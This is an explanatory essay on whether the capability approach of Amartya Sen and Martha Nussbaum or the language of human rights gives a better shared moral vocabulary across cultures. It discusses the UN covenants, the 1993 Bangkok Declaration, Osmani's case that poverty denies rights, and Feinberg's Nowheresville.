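# Capabilities or human rights as a shared moral vocabulary across cultures

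## What human rights and capabilities are

Human rights and capabilities are two vocabularies for stating what every person may fairly expect from her society. A human right is a claim a person can make on others, while a capability is a real opportunity to do or be something if she chooses. Human rights are a much older idea and are backed by treaties. The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced the capability approach in a 1979 lecture, and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a theory of justice on it. Sen and Nussbaum both hold that many human rights are rights to capabilities. Which vocabulary people in very different cultures can share depends a good deal on what the terms mean.

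### Rights as moral claims and as law

A human right is an urgent, justified claim that a person has simply by being human, whether or not any law recognises it. The examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Rights* include freedom of religion, a fair trial, education and freedom from torture. If a government legalises torture, its prisoners still have a right not to be tortured, and the government also wrongs them by passing the law. People have long doubted whether such claims exist. Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, recalls that the English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham dismissed natural rights as "nonsense upon stilts" only two or three years after the French declaration of 1789.

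Human rights cover only part of morality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Rights* points out that they do not settle whether lying is wrong in itself or what friends and lovers owe one another. Some philosophers go further and treat human rights as minimum standards. Henry Shue, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, places them at the "lower limits on tolerable human conduct". Minimum standards leave each country wide room to decide the rest by its own customs and votes, which helps anyone who wants agreement across cultures. But the concept also allows a long and ambitious list, and governments have written one.

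The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in Paris on 10 December 1948. The United Nations describes the values in its thirty articles as ones that "transcend cultures, nations and regions". The declaration does not bind states, as Saylor Academy's teaching material notes, but treaties and constitutions have since incorporated many of its articles. The two most important treaties both date from 16 December 1966. The United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) commits each state "to respect and to ensure" rights such as a fair trial, freedom of religion and the vote, and to provide an effective remedy for violations, even when the violator is an official. The United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) imposes looser duties. Each state undertakes to "take steps", to the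 maximum of its available resources, towards the full realisation of rights to food, housing, health, education and work, including periodic paid holidays for workers.

Someone beaten by the police can therefore point to something the state owes her today, while someone without a home can mostly point only to a duty to make progress. A few duties in the economic and social covenant are not gradual. States must guarantee its rights without discrimination, and a state that lacks free, compulsory primary schooling when it joins has two years to draw up a plan for it. The United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026) lists 175 parties to the civil and political covenant and 173 to the economic and social one as of 30 April 2026.

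Philosophers disagree about how the moral claims relate to the treaty articles. Jones (2017), in *Human rights*, reports that some reject the view that legal human rights are moral rights translated into law. Under the definition above, a treaty can leave out a real human right, and a government's signature does not prove that a moral claim is sound.

The word "right" also covers several different relations between people. The most important here is the claim-right, which consists in someone else's owing the holder a particular act or omission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* illustrates it with wages. A contract gives an employee a claim to her pay, which means that her employer has a duty to her to pay it. More generally, A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it, called the correlative duty. Because the duty is owed to A in particular,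 an employer who keeps the money wrongs the employee and doesn't merely behave badly. By contrast, a person who picks up a shell on a beach has a right to do so in the thin sense that she has no duty to leave it there, but nobody owes her the shell.

Some claim-rights, such as a child's right not to be abused, bind everyone without a contract. A moral right to adequate food fits this pattern less easily, because when no treaty or law specifies who must provide the food, it is harder for a hungry person to say who has failed her.

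### What a person can do and be

Sen starts from the lives people lead. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as voting or being well nourished. A capability is a person's real opportunity to achieve a functioning if she chooses to. His best-known illustration is Mahatma Gandhi, who fasted in protest against British rule in India. While fasting, Gandhi was as undernourished as a starving famine victim, but he could have eaten and the victim could not, so only Gandhi had the capability to be well nourished.

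The political theorist Susan Okin objected that Sen stretches the word "freedom" too far when he applies it to things like health and food. Sen replied that he had never called being well fed a freedom. He meant the opportunity to be well fed, which a person may choose not to use. This reply suits food better than some public goods. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, Sen also holds that eradicating malaria from an area enlarges its residents' capability, although it does not give them more options (nobody there can now choose to live with malaria). Here "capability" seems less like a count of choices than a judgement about how good the available lives are.

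Sen argues against judging people's position by their income by comparing two people with equal incomes, one of them disabled. The disabled person can do far less with the same money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) distinguishes two losses in the version from Sen's 1979 lecture. A wheelchair user can go only where a wheelchair can go, and she must also spend part of her income on the chair, which leaves less for everything else. Judging the two people by their satisfaction instead can also mislead. If the disabled person is easily pleased and the other is hard to please, a policy of equalising satisfaction would send the extra money to the person who needs it less. People who live in long deprivation also tend to lower their expectations, so their contentment is weak evidence that they are doing well.

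A conversion factor is a feature of a person or her surroundings that affects how much opportunity she gets from a given resource. Sen groups the sources of variation under four heads:

- differences of body and mind, such as disability or proneness to illness;
- resources outside the person, such as public health care and helpful neighbours;
- the environment, including climate, epidemics and local crime;
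- a person's position relative to others, as when the clothes she needs "to appear in public without shame" (Adam Smith's phrase) cost more in a rich society.

A bicycle is a resource, but it gives its owner mobility only if she is physically able to ride it, the road is usable and local custom lets her ride.

A person can have a legal right to vote without having the capability to vote. A woman may have every legal right to vote but lack the capability because the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport. Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights reflects this difference by giving citizens both "the right and the opportunity" to vote.

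### Nussbaum's list and Sen's refusal

None of these definitions settles which capabilities matter. Being able to choose among ten brands of washing powder is a capability too, on a neutral reading of the word. Nussbaum's answer is a list of ten, which she wants national constitutions to guarantee to everyone up to a threshold. Nussbaum, in *Human Rights and Human Capabilities*, gives the entries at some length; in brief they are:

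1. Life: living to the end of a human life of normal length.
2. Bodily health: good health, including reproductive health, with adequate food and shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: free movement, safety from assault, and choice in sexual and reproductive matters.
4. Senses, imagination and thought: the use of an educated mind, with freedom of expression and worship.
5. Emotions: love, grief, gratitude and justified anger, in a life that fear has not blighted.
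6. Practical reason: forming a conception of the good and planning one's life by it.
7. Affiliation: living with and for others, and having the standing of an equal.
8. Other species: living with concern for animals, plants and the natural world.
9. Play: laughter and recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: political participation, and property and work on equal terms with others.

Nussbaum words some of the entries as rights. Under "control over one's environment," she includes "the right of political participation" and equal property rights. This wording is deliberate, since she calls her approach a species of human rights approach. She also leaves countries with different histories considerable room to specify the entries in their own way.

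Sen objects to a single list of capabilities that theorists fix for every society and every purpose, but he accepts lists made for particular uses. In 1989 the economist Mahbub ul Haq asked him to help develop what became the Human Development Index, which rests on a very short list, and he calls Nussbaum's list extremely useful for stating minimal rights against deprivation. A list for measuring poverty, however, may not suit the drafting of basic rights. Priorities also change with conditions. In India in 1947 it was reasonable to concentrate on elementary education and basic health, but with the internet, the ability to communicate across the country has come to matter to all Indians. People also learn from argument. Feminist economists, for instance, drew attention to freedoms that hardly anyone had recognised clearly, such as freedom from fixed family roles. A permanently fixed list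 would give no weight to anything it left out, and would take the decision away from the people who have to live with it.

Sen founded the capability approach but will not say which capabilities count, so one may fairly ask what use the approach is. Part of his answer is that people can agree on a ranking without agreeing on the values behind it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which four people weigh literacy relative to health at ½, ⅓, ¼ and ⅕. They compare one package of one unit of literacy and two of health with another of two units of literacy and one of health. If health counts as 1 and literacy as *w*, the health-heavy package is worth *w* + 2 and the literacy-heavy package 2*w* + 1. The difference is 1 − *w*, which is positive for all four people, so they all prefer the health-heavy package. The agreement is limited, because a fifth person who valued literacy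 above health would prefer the literacy-heavy package.

### Bangkok, 1993

The choice of words became political in the 1990s, when governments were preparing for a world conference on human rights in Vienna. Asian governments met in Bangkok from 29 March to 2 April 1993. Chuan Leekpai, the Thai prime minister, told the meeting that changes in practice must come primarily from within, and The Independent reported that listeners took this as criticism of Western attempts to attach human rights conditions to aid and trade. In the United Nations' *Final Declaration of the Regional Meeting for Asia* (1993), known as the Bangkok Declaration, the governments reaffirmed the Universal Declaration and recognised human rights as "universal in nature", but asked for attention to "national and regional particularities" and to differing historical, cultural and religious backgrounds. They also opposed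 making aid conditional on human rights. In the same years, advocates of "Asian values" claimed that the region had its own ethic, which talk of individual rights did not fit well. The phrase "Asian values" does not appear in the declaration, but the passage on particularities was plainly convenient for anyone who held that view. Wong (1993), in *Human rights*, described the text as a catalogue of "qualifications and escape clauses". The governments did not speak for everyone in the region. Walsh (1993), in *Report on the Bangkok Preparatory Meetings*, covers a separate meeting that Asia-Pacific non-governmental organisations held in the preceding days. Sen makes the general point using the example of Iranian dissidents, who are Iranians disagreeing with their own government and would be insulted by being called ambassadors of Western values.

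### Four meanings of "cross-culturally acceptable"

To ask whether a moral vocabulary is acceptable across cultures is to run four questions together.

One question is whether people use the words. Both vocabularies are widely used. Each covenant has more than 170 parties, and Nussbaum reports that almost all nations publish their own human development reports, following the United Nations Development Programme, which has issued capability-based reports since 1990. But governments sign and publish for many reasons, including reputation, and a vocabulary can be widely used with very little conviction.

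Translation is a separate problem because a translated term can express a different claim. The United Nations covenant on economic and social rights has equally authoritative texts in Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish, but ordinary readers may still understand them differently. If a translator renders the employee's claim to her wages with a word for what a decent employer gives, readers might prefer the sentence to the original, but it would no longer mean that her employer owes her the money. "Capability" can change meaning in a similar way. If the local word means skill or talent, it leaves out external obstacles such as the polling station 200 kilometres away.

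People may also endorse the content for their own reasons. Sen's example is Akbar, the Mughal emperor who argued and legislated for religious freedom in Agra, without needing a European theory of rights, while the Inquisitions continued in Europe. Sen judges a claim by whether it would survive open and informed discussion that includes outsiders. By this test, a censored public's silence is evidence neither for nor against a claim. This is reasonable, but it makes endorsement hard to observe in some of the countries where the dispute is sharpest.

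Authorship, finally, concerns whether the people bound by a text helped write it. The governments at Bangkok also made a complaint of this kind when they called for a more democratic United Nations and more representation of developing countries in its Centre for Human Rights. A person can agree with that complaint and still accept every article of both covenants. Sen's resistance to a canonical list is also largely about authorship. He objects to theorists choosing such a list "without any general social discussion or public reasoning", but does not argue that any of Nussbaum's ten entries is wrong. His objection would seem to stand even if every reader in every country agreed with all ten on first seeing them.

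## The case for capabilities as the basis of human rights

Sen and Nussbaum agree that many human rights are rights to capabilities, but they argue for it differently. Sen starts from freedom and asks which freedoms matter enough to justify demands on other people. Nussbaum starts from the confusion she finds in talk about rights and uses capabilities to clear some of it up. She also claims, as Sen does not, that people who speak of capabilities avoid the suspicion of promoting a Western idea.

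### Which freedoms become human rights

Sen (2004), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Rights*, treats a declaration of human rights as a moral statement, comparable to the utilitarian's statement that everyone's happiness counts. This is how he answers Bentham, who held that real rights come only from real laws. Sen agrees that a declaration has no legal force by itself, but thinks this doesn't affect whether the moral statement is right. In his view, Bentham should have compared his own moral view, on which only utility matters in itself, with one on which people's freedoms matter too.

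On Sen's view, someone who declares a human right asserts that a certain freedom is important and that other people should therefore consider what they can reasonably do to secure it. This makes the right a claim on others, whereas a freedom is a fact about a person's situation. People have many freedoms that nobody else needs to think about, so Sen sets two thresholds that a freedom must meet to be the basis of a human right. It must be important enough to justify asking others to give it substantial attention, and others must be able to make a material difference to it, a condition he calls "social influenceability".

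The freedom to receive medical care for a serious health problem passes both tests for a human right, because a person's life may depend on it and other people can help secure it by training doctors, building clinics and paying for treatment. Sen grants that the freedom to achieve tranquillity may also be extremely important to a person, but it fails because he thinks tranquillity is too inward for others to guarantee. Freedom from phone calls by neighbours she detests fails because it is not important enough, even though the neighbours could easily stop calling.

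Sen does not say how high either threshold is. He leaves that to public discussion, and whether a freedom meets the thresholds depends a good deal on how people describe it. Nussbaum's list includes an emotional life not blighted by fear and anxiety, which is fairly close to tranquillity, and she thinks governments can help by supporting forms of human association that foster emotional development. Someone who wanted a right to tranquillity could restate it in her terms, and it might then pass Sen's test. Two countries could apply the same thresholds in good faith and arrive at different lists of rights. Sen would probably not mind, since he regards continuing dispute as normal in any moral theory, but such differences make the thresholds less useful to anyone who needs a settled text.

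Sen also holds that a right can pass both thresholds even if it can't yet be fully met or doesn't belong in the law. A poor country may be unable to treat every patient this year, but the right to medical care still stands because people can work to build the institutions that would make it achievable. Sen argues that a wife's right to be consulted in family decisions can plausibly pass both thresholds, even in a traditionally sexist society, but he would not have the police arrest a husband who failed to consult her.

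Many of the freedoms that qualify as human rights are opportunities, and Sen treats these as rights to capabilities. His 2005 article gives the example of an immigrant. There is a strong argument that she should be free to keep her ancestral way of life, but it does not follow that she should keep it whether she wants to or not. If her right is to a capability, neither community elders who hold her to the old customs nor officials who want her to give them up can appeal to it. Sen does not extend this account to all human rights, because capabilities do not adequately cover process freedoms, which concern how things are decided or done, as in the right to a proper trial.

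### Two ways of having a right

Nussbaum came to the subject independently of Sen, through Aristotle, who used human capability (*dunamis* in Greek) to describe some of the aims of good government. In *Capabilities and Human Rights*, Nussbaum (1997) complains that people who use the word "right" often disagree about whether rights exist before the state does, whether groups can hold them, and what a right is a right to. A right to housing, for instance, could be a right to a certain amount of money, to satisfaction with one's housing, or to a real opportunity to live somewhere decent.

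In comments on a set of Sen's lectures published in 1987, the English philosopher Bernard Williams suggested starting from basic human capabilities rather than basic human rights. Nussbaum quotes him as finding the notion of a basic human right "obscure enough" and wanting any language of rights to be derived from capabilities. He added that the relation between the two concepts was an unsolved problem, and Nussbaum presents her article as a contribution to solving it.

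Her answer depends on separating two uses of the word "right". Someone who says "A has a right to X" means that A has a justified claim to X simply because she is human. Someone who says "country C gives its citizens the right to X" usually means that the state is meeting that claim. Suppose a woman wants a job, but employers where she lives refuse to hire women and someone will beat her if she goes out to look for one. She has a right to seek work in the first sense, and nothing her family or government does can change that. But her country has not given her that right in the second sense, even if its laws allow her to seek work.

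For Nussbaum, giving someone a right of this sort means securing a combined capability, her term for a developed personal ability together with outside conditions that allow its use. The woman who wants a job may have the ability she needs but lack the outside conditions. A person can also lack the ability itself, as when the authorities systematically keep a citizen from learning anything about religion. He doesn't really have religious liberty, even if no law stops him from choosing a faith.

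The same reasoning applies to voting. In many countries women have a nominal right of political participation, but their families keep them secluded and threaten them with violence if they leave the house. Nussbaum says these women lack the right in the sense that matters for judging their country. She also gives the example of India, whose constitution guarantees sex equality. When she wrote, most of the religious codes in India's civil law treated men and women unequally, and the courts had struck down very few of the unequal provisions. She concludes that Indian women did not have equal rights, because they lacked the capabilities to function as equals.

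A lawyer might well resist this conclusion. A woman whose relatives keep her from the polling station has a moral claim to vote but lacks the capability to do so. She also has a legal entitlement to vote, which she can cite when she complains, and Nussbaum's two uses of "right" leave no obvious place for it. Saying that she has no right to vote because nobody has made it effective risks giving up her best argument against the officials who should be protecting her. Nussbaum could still make the narrower claim that a government cannot show it has secured a right merely by pointing to the law that grants it.

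It also follows that Williams gets only part of what he wanted. Capabilities explain what a country has achieved when it secures a right, but in the other sense of the word, the right comes first and is the reason for securing the capability. Nussbaum does connect that kind of right with what she calls basic capabilities, the inborn powers a person has before any education, such as the undeveloped power of moral reasoning. Without some feature like this, she finds the appeal to rights "quite mysterious". Yet she accepts that someone can recognise these powers in other people and still deny that those people have any claims, as has happened through much of history. Getting from the powers to the claims requires a further moral premise, that beings with such powers deserve support in developing and using them. This premise is plausible, but it isn't a fact about capabilities, and someone who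 doubts that human rights exist will doubt it too.

### Unequal spending for equal shelter

Nussbaum thinks it is clear that a secured right to political or religious liberty is a capability. She is more cautious about economic rights such as shelter or a decent income, which one could plausibly analyse as rights to resources. She still prefers capabilities here because people in different situations can end up with different capabilities even when a government gives them the same resources.

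Suppose a state gives two women the same grant to build a house. One builds it, but the other is too ill to build or maintain a house, or her male relatives take the money, as custom or even the law allows. (Nussbaum uses these obstacles in a 2000 article.) If the right to shelter is a right to a sum of money, the state has treated the women equally and owes neither anything more. But if it is a right to a capability, the state has done what it should only for the first woman. To give the second the same capability, it will have to spend more on her, perhaps on something other than housing, such as medical treatment. If her relatives are the obstacle, the state may need to change property law, which a larger grant would not do.

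Nussbaum makes a similar argument about education. In many parts of the world, making women literate costs more than making men literate because women face obstacles from traditional hierarchy and prejudice, so a government that spends equally on both will tend to preserve the inequality. She also points to India, whose constitution provided for affirmative action for formerly despised castes and tribal groups. She credits this policy with a crucial role in bringing lower-caste parties into the governing coalition of the late 1990s. That is a large causal claim to rest on one country's history, but her argument about the purpose of unequal spending doesn't depend on it.

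Nussbaum also takes from Sen an example of how contentment can mislead a government. In 1944, the year after the great famine in Bengal, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out a survey that included many widows and widowers. Only 2.5 per cent of the widows reported that they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 48.5 per cent of the widowers. For "indifferent" health alone, the figures were zero and 45.6 per cent. Widows in India were known to be badly off, in health as in much else. Nussbaum's explanation is that women who had long gone hungry, and whom others regarded as virtually dead, did not think of their exhaustion as illness. The survey recorded only what people said about their health, so her explanation relies on outside evidence about the widows' condition. If that evidence is sound, a government guided by reported satisfaction would have directed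 medical care to the widowers and overlooked the widows' poor health.

None of this shows how much more a state should spend on the people who are hardest to help. Nussbaum says that one can use capabilities to compare people's lives without holding that everyone should have equal capabilities. She also leaves it to public debate where exactly to set many of her thresholds. Bringing someone with a severe disability up to even a modest threshold might be very expensive, and two people who accept her analysis of the right to shelter could still disagree about how much to spend on it.

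### Whether rights are goals or limits

Sen and Nussbaum disagree about what follows from seeing rights as capabilities. Their disagreement concerns the American libertarian Robert Nozick's view that rights, most prominently property rights, are "side-constraints", meaning limits that nobody may cross even for a great public good. Sen objects that absolute property rights could leave people to starve in a famine while others lawfully hold more than they need. Since that seems wrong, he argues, people should judge rights partly by their consequences and treat them as goals for society to promote.

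Nussbaum thinks Sen has confused an objection to Nozick's list of rights with an objection to treating rights as limits. The famine is an excellent reason to think Nozick was wrong about which rights people have, because nobody has a right to keep a surplus while others are dying. But one can correct that mistake by changing the list and still treat the rights on it as limits. People ordinarily use human rights this way in international debate. A government may pursue the public good as it understands it, provided it does not violate any right on the list. Nussbaum wants her ten capabilities to be both goals and limits, so that a state must pursue them and must not sacrifice them to its other goals.

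Nussbaum seems to be right that Sen's famine example does not refute side-constraints in general, but her own position has a different difficulty. Everyone can respect a right against assault at the same time, simply by not assaulting anybody. But a right to health or education takes money and staff, so a poor government may be unable to secure every capability on the list for every citizen, and it would then cross a limit whatever it did. Nussbaum accepts that this will happen. She and Sen both give political liberty and freedom of conscience a high priority, and she says that viewing capabilities as "rather like side-constraints" helps explain why the remaining failures are tragic and why the people who suffer them still have an urgent claim. This preserves the moral seriousness of rights but makes them less like the firm limits Nozick had in mind.

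### From poverty to a denial of rights

The development economist Siddiqur Rahman Osmani uses Sen's ideas to argue that poverty is itself a denial of human rights. This is a stronger claim than that rights violations cause poverty, which hardly anyone would dispute. Osmani (2005), in *Poverty and Human Rights*, sets out the argument as a syllogism:

1. Poverty is the failure to achieve certain basic capabilities.
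2. Many human rights are rights to certain basic capabilities.
3. Therefore, poverty is the denial of a range of human rights.

"Basic capabilities" here means elementary opportunities, such as being able to eat adequately or avoid preventable disease. Nussbaum uses the term differently, for inborn powers. Osmani takes the first premise from Sen and regards it as widely accepted. The premise rests on Sen's point that people with the same income can have very different capabilities.

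Osmani defends the second premise by appealing to what states owe under the human rights treaties, as the treaty bodies interpret them. Under the right to food, a state must not seize peasants' land or block food supplies to its enemies in a civil war. It must also stop other people from violating the right, for example when a landlord illegally tries to evict a tenant from the land he lives on. And if people remain hungry through nobody's malice, the state must create conditions in which they can get food, or feed them itself if they are too old to work and have no one to look after them. A right not to be interfered with would explain only the first of these duties. Osmani argues that a right to the capability to be free from hunger explains them all, because each duty protects or promotes that capability.

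The syllogism has a gap. Even if many human rights are rights to basic capabilities, there may not be a human right to every basic capability, so some forms of poverty might fall outside human rights. The gap hardly matters for hunger, homelessness and lack of medical care, since the covenant on economic and social rights names food, housing and health. It matters more for other capabilities that Osmani counts as basic, such as being able to appear in public with dignity. He would need to show separately that people have a human right to these, perhaps by using Sen's two thresholds.

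Osmani also argues that not every denial of a right makes someone poor. A tyrant who silences a rich opponent violates the man's rights without impoverishing him. Osmani counts a denial of rights as poverty only if the right corresponds to a capability that the society considers basic and a lack of command over economic resources contributes to the denial. Ill health from lack of access to basic care is therefore poverty, but ill health from a genetic disorder is not in itself. The resources need not be the person's own money. If a clinic turns a woman away because of her ethnicity and she falls ill as a result, Osmani would call this poverty because she lacked access to a resource she needed, even though the main cause is discrimination.

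In practice, the argument changes how we describe a hungry person. An income measure places her below the poverty line, and helping her may be generous or efficient. If Osmani is right, she has a claim that others are failing to meet. He assigns the duty to meet it mainly to the state, so his argument is strongest where a government could have prevented the hunger and did not. It is harder to apply where the government is too poor or too weak to do much about it.

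### The claim that capabilities are less Western

The arguments so far do not depend on whether people outside the West find capabilities less foreign than rights. Nussbaum makes that further claim in a short article, Carnegie Council's *The Capabilities Advantage to Promoting Women's Human Rights* (2000). Many people, she writes, believe the language of rights is strongly linked to one cultural and historical tradition, but the language of capabilities has no such link. People in every culture ask themselves what they are able to do and what opportunities they have. Someone who speaks of capabilities therefore does not even appear to be favouring a Western idea.

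Nussbaum does not herself believe that rights are Western. In the Carnegie Council article she calls the belief "not very accurate". She says the term "rights" is associated with the European Enlightenment, but the ideas that make it up have deep roots in many traditions. She argues that capability language "enables us to bypass this troublesome debate". This advantage depends on audiences holding a belief she considers largely mistaken, and it would shrink if someone persuaded them otherwise.

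Sen prefers to challenge the belief that rights are a Western idea. When the American political scientist Samuel Huntington claims that a tradition of individual rights is unique to the West, Sen answers with historical examples. He cites the emperor Akbar, the Japanese prince Shotoku, whose constitution of 604 required rulers to discuss important decisions with many people, and Nelson Mandela, who as a boy learned about democracy from local meetings where everyone who wanted to speak could. These examples are better evidence for traditions of tolerance and public discussion than for the specific idea that an individual has claims against her ruler, although Akbar's view that the government had a duty to uphold religious freedom comes close to it. Still, if Sen persuades his readers, they do not need the language of capabilities to get around their objection to rights. Switching to that language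 to avoid the argument would also leave their mistaken belief uncorrected.

In her 1997 article, Nussbaum reports that she revised her list of capabilities after visiting development projects in India, giving more weight to bodily integrity, dignity and control over one's environment. She had played these down in earlier versions partly because Western feminists had often criticised ideas of this kind as "male" and "Western". This is only one philosopher's account of her own visits, but it suggests that critics can attach the label "Western" to the content of a capability list as easily as to the word "rights", and that they can be wrong when they do.

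Nussbaum's case therefore contains two theses that need separate support. The first is that capabilities explain what many human rights are rights to, and what it takes to secure them. The second is that people in different cultures will accept capability language more readily than rights language. Either thesis could be true while the other is false, since people's liking for a word doesn't determine whether the philosophical account behind it is correct. Philosophers can test the first thesis by argument, as Nussbaum does with the woman and her housing grant, but testing the second requires asking people in other countries how they react to the language. Sen defends a version of the first thesis and does not rely on the second.

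Neither Sen nor Nussbaum proposes to give up rights. Sen says that the two concepts go well together as long as nobody tries to absorb either one into the other, and Nussbaum says in the 2000 article that her approach "fundamentally relies on human rights". One reason for caution is that using the word "capability" does not commit a speaker to Nussbaum's liberal version of the approach. A theorist could draw up a list that gave the traditional freedoms much less weight, or could let the government push people into functionings it valued and penalise those who refused. Nussbaum notes that some Catholic natural-law thinkers do favour steering citizens in this way. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, she argues that capabilities give better guidance on justice than "at least some accounts of human rights". But they can help us build a conception of justice, so she adds, only if we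 specify a definite set of capabilities as the most important ones to protect. People everywhere may well ask themselves what they are able to do without agreeing on which abilities belong in that set.

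## The case for keeping the language of rights

A government could give everyone the capabilities on Nussbaum's list and still leave out something that rights provide. In 1970, nine years before Sen's lecture, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg used a thought experiment about a place where hardly anyone has rights to describe what would be missing.

### Nowheresville

In *The Nature and Value of Rights*, Feinberg (1970) imagines Nowheresville, a world without rights that he makes as pleasant as he can. Its people are kinder than people in the real world. They have duties, but only in the sense that there are things they must do, and they don't owe these things to one another. A motorist stops at a red light because the law requires it. If he drives through and hits someone, he has broken the law, but the injured driver has no grievance against him. People give to charity because they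 think they must, but no poor person can demand a share. A master may reward a servant for exceptionally good work, but the servant has nothing to complain about if the master doesn't.

Promises and contracts are harder to fit in, because they normally give someone a claim. Feinberg includes them by supposing that people owe it to God or a sovereign to keep them. A borrower who fails to repay a loan therefore wrongs the sovereign, not the lender. Feinberg compares the borrower to a small boy who has kicked his brother. The boy will happily apologise to his father, who punished him, but resents having to apologise to his brother, because that would mean accepting that his brother is someone he can wrong.

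The residents lack the practice of claiming. If Smith owes Jones five dollars, any bystander can say that the money belongs to Jones, but only Jones or someone acting for him can claim it. Jones can also release Smith from the debt. For Feinberg, Smith has a duty to pay because the money is due to Jones, so the right comes before the duty. He thinks that having rights enables people to "look others in the eye" as equals, and he suggests that human dignity may simply be the recognisable capacity to assert claims.

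Suppose Nowheresville's rulers read Nussbaum and decide, out of kindness, to secure all ten of her capabilities. A woman who could not see a doctor now can. If the rulers later close her clinic to pay for a palace, she loses a capability. Her neighbours may pity her or think the rulers heartless, but she cannot say that the rulers have taken something they owed her. Nussbaum might answer that nobody in Nowheresville has all ten capabilities, since her list includes equal standing and a right of political participation. That seems correct, but these entries give people claims against their rulers because Nussbaum has written claims into them, not because they are capabilities.

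Course notes from Pomona College raise the natural objection that residents of Nowheresville, Feinberg's imagined society without rights, can still criticise one another. If a neighbour dumps rubbish in a woman's yard, she can tell him he has broken his duty, which puts social pressure on him much as a claim would. Neither criticism nor a claim will keep the rubbish out by itself. Further notes from the college set out Feinberg's view that everyone in Nowheresville is equally well placed to object, so the owner of the yard has no more of a complaint than a passer-by. This explains well what she has lost. But Feinberg offers no evidence for the psychological claim that she would also lose her self-respect, and some Confucian philosophers deny it.

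Feinberg's argument also supports fewer rights than the treaties contain. He thinks a right requires someone else to have a duty, and where food or teachers are very scarce, there may be no particular person who has a duty to provide them. He therefore finds it odd to say that everyone, even in pre-industrial societies, already has the Universal Declaration's right to "periodic holidays with pay". But he has some sympathy for people who talk this way. He says an unmet need gives a person a claim "against the world, even if against no one in particular", and calling that claim a right is a forceful way to urge states to let it guide their policies. For economic rights, then, the advantage of rights language depends on whether anyone can identify who has the duties, which is a problem for capabilities too.

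### The four roles Nussbaum leaves to rights

Nussbaum builds on Aristotle but calls his theory "grossly defective" because it lacks an account of basic human rights, especially rights against government interference. In her 1997 article, she gives the language of rights four roles.

One role of the language of rights is to remind people that they have justified claims, whatever the world around them has done about those claims. This is close to Feinberg's point, and it is the role that the language of capabilities is least able to take over, since recognising a person's powers does not commit anyone to recognising her claims.

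Rights language also conveys urgency. Nussbaum thinks that a list of things people ought to be able to do and be has only "a vague normative resonance", whereas people understand at once that the items on a list of fundamental rights are especially important. This effect depends on the audience and will be weaker where people distrust the word "rights". Governments may also weaken it by calling too many things rights.

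The third role of rights language is to emphasise choice. It adds less here, because a capability is already an opportunity that a person may decline, but the emphasis may help in practice. Officials can count the women who vote more easily than the women who could vote if they wanted to, and a government that measures only turnout may come to neglect women's freedom to choose whether to vote.

Finally, people can use rights language to preserve their agreement while they disagree about how to analyse a right. They can go on defending a right to housing, for instance, while they argue about what it entitles people to. This ambiguity is a defect to a philosopher but very useful to delegates who have to agree on a text by a deadline. The drawback is that two governments can sign the same article and mean different things by it.

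Nussbaum also explains why she increasingly worded her own list in terms of rights. She wanted to connect it with international human rights documents and to stress its ties to liberal theories of rights at a time of "widespread reaction against the Enlightenment and its heritage". The second aim is in tension with her later argument for capability language, because using the language of rights to show her liberal allegiance makes it harder for her list to avoid the dispute over whether rights are Western.

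### Natasha's evening out

Sen uses the example of Natasha, who has decided after some thought to go out for the evening, to show why he leaves process freedoms outside his thesis. If the "authoritarian guardians of society" make her stay at home, they take away her opportunity to go out and also override her decision. If they instead order her to leave the house, she does what she would have done anyway, but by forcing her they still violate what Sen calls the process aspect of her freedom. If they make her stay in and polish other people's shoes, she clearly loses an opportunity as well.

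The example separates rights from capabilities imperfectly. When the guardians order Natasha out, she can no longer choose to stay in, so someone could say that her capabilities have shrunk. Sen allows that a plausible account of opportunity may include having options, and he says only that she loses more opportunity when the guardians make her do something she would not have chosen. His remark about trials separates the two more clearly. A court that sentences a man without a proper trial may violate his human rights even if a fair trial would have put him in the same prison with the same opportunities.

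Sen's other argument starts from the fact that women tend to live longer than men when both receive the same medical care. Someone who cared only about equalising the capability to live long could therefore argue for giving men more care. Sen thinks this would violate an important requirement of fairness, since women would receive less care than men for the same health problems. He concludes that fairness in the process could reasonably override equality of capability here.

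Nussbaum could reply that she asks governments to bring everyone up to a threshold, not to make everyone's capabilities equal. This solves the problem only if both sexes reach the threshold. Suppose a country set the threshold at 75 years of life, and women there lived to 77 on average and men to 73. Giving men priority in hospitals might then bring more people up to the threshold, but it would be just as unfair to women who had the same illnesses as the men.

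The case also complicates Nussbaum's argument for spending more on women's literacy. If a government may spend unequally to equalise literacy, it seems that it may do the same to equalise lifespans. One difference is that prejudice holds women back from reading, while Sen describes men's shorter lives as a "natural masculine handicap". But this can't be the whole explanation, because Sen thinks a disabled person is worse off than others with the same income whether or not her disability is natural. It seems more important that the hospital gives a woman less than a man with the same need because she is a woman. She has a complaint about how the hospital treats her that lifespan figures will not show.

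Sen uses the American philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice to show that capabilities cover only part of what justice involves. Rawls gives priority to liberty, requires that positions and offices be open to all, and judges the distribution of advantages by people's shares of "primary goods" such as income. Sen would replace primary goods with capabilities, but he leaves the other parts of justice to liberty and fair procedure.

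### Equal status before government

The philosopher Linda Barclay makes a similar argument against Nussbaum in *The importance of equal respect* (2016). International human rights law requires every government to treat all people as having equal status. She argues that nobody can fully explain the importance of this requirement in the language of capabilities alone.

John Vorhaus's review of Barclay's book *Disability with Dignity* (2019) describes two of her arguments. One is that discrimination is wrong even when its victims keep a sufficient level of capabilities. If a government office refuses to serve a wealthy man because of his ethnicity, and he gets the same service at another office down the road, he remains above every capability threshold, but the first office has treated him as an inferior. Barclay's other argument is about dignity. Nussbaum says that all fundamental entitlements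 are capabilities, and people may decline to use a capability, yet she does not want governments to let people choose whether to be treated with dignity. Barclay concludes that being treated with dignity by others matters more than always having the opportunity for such treatment.

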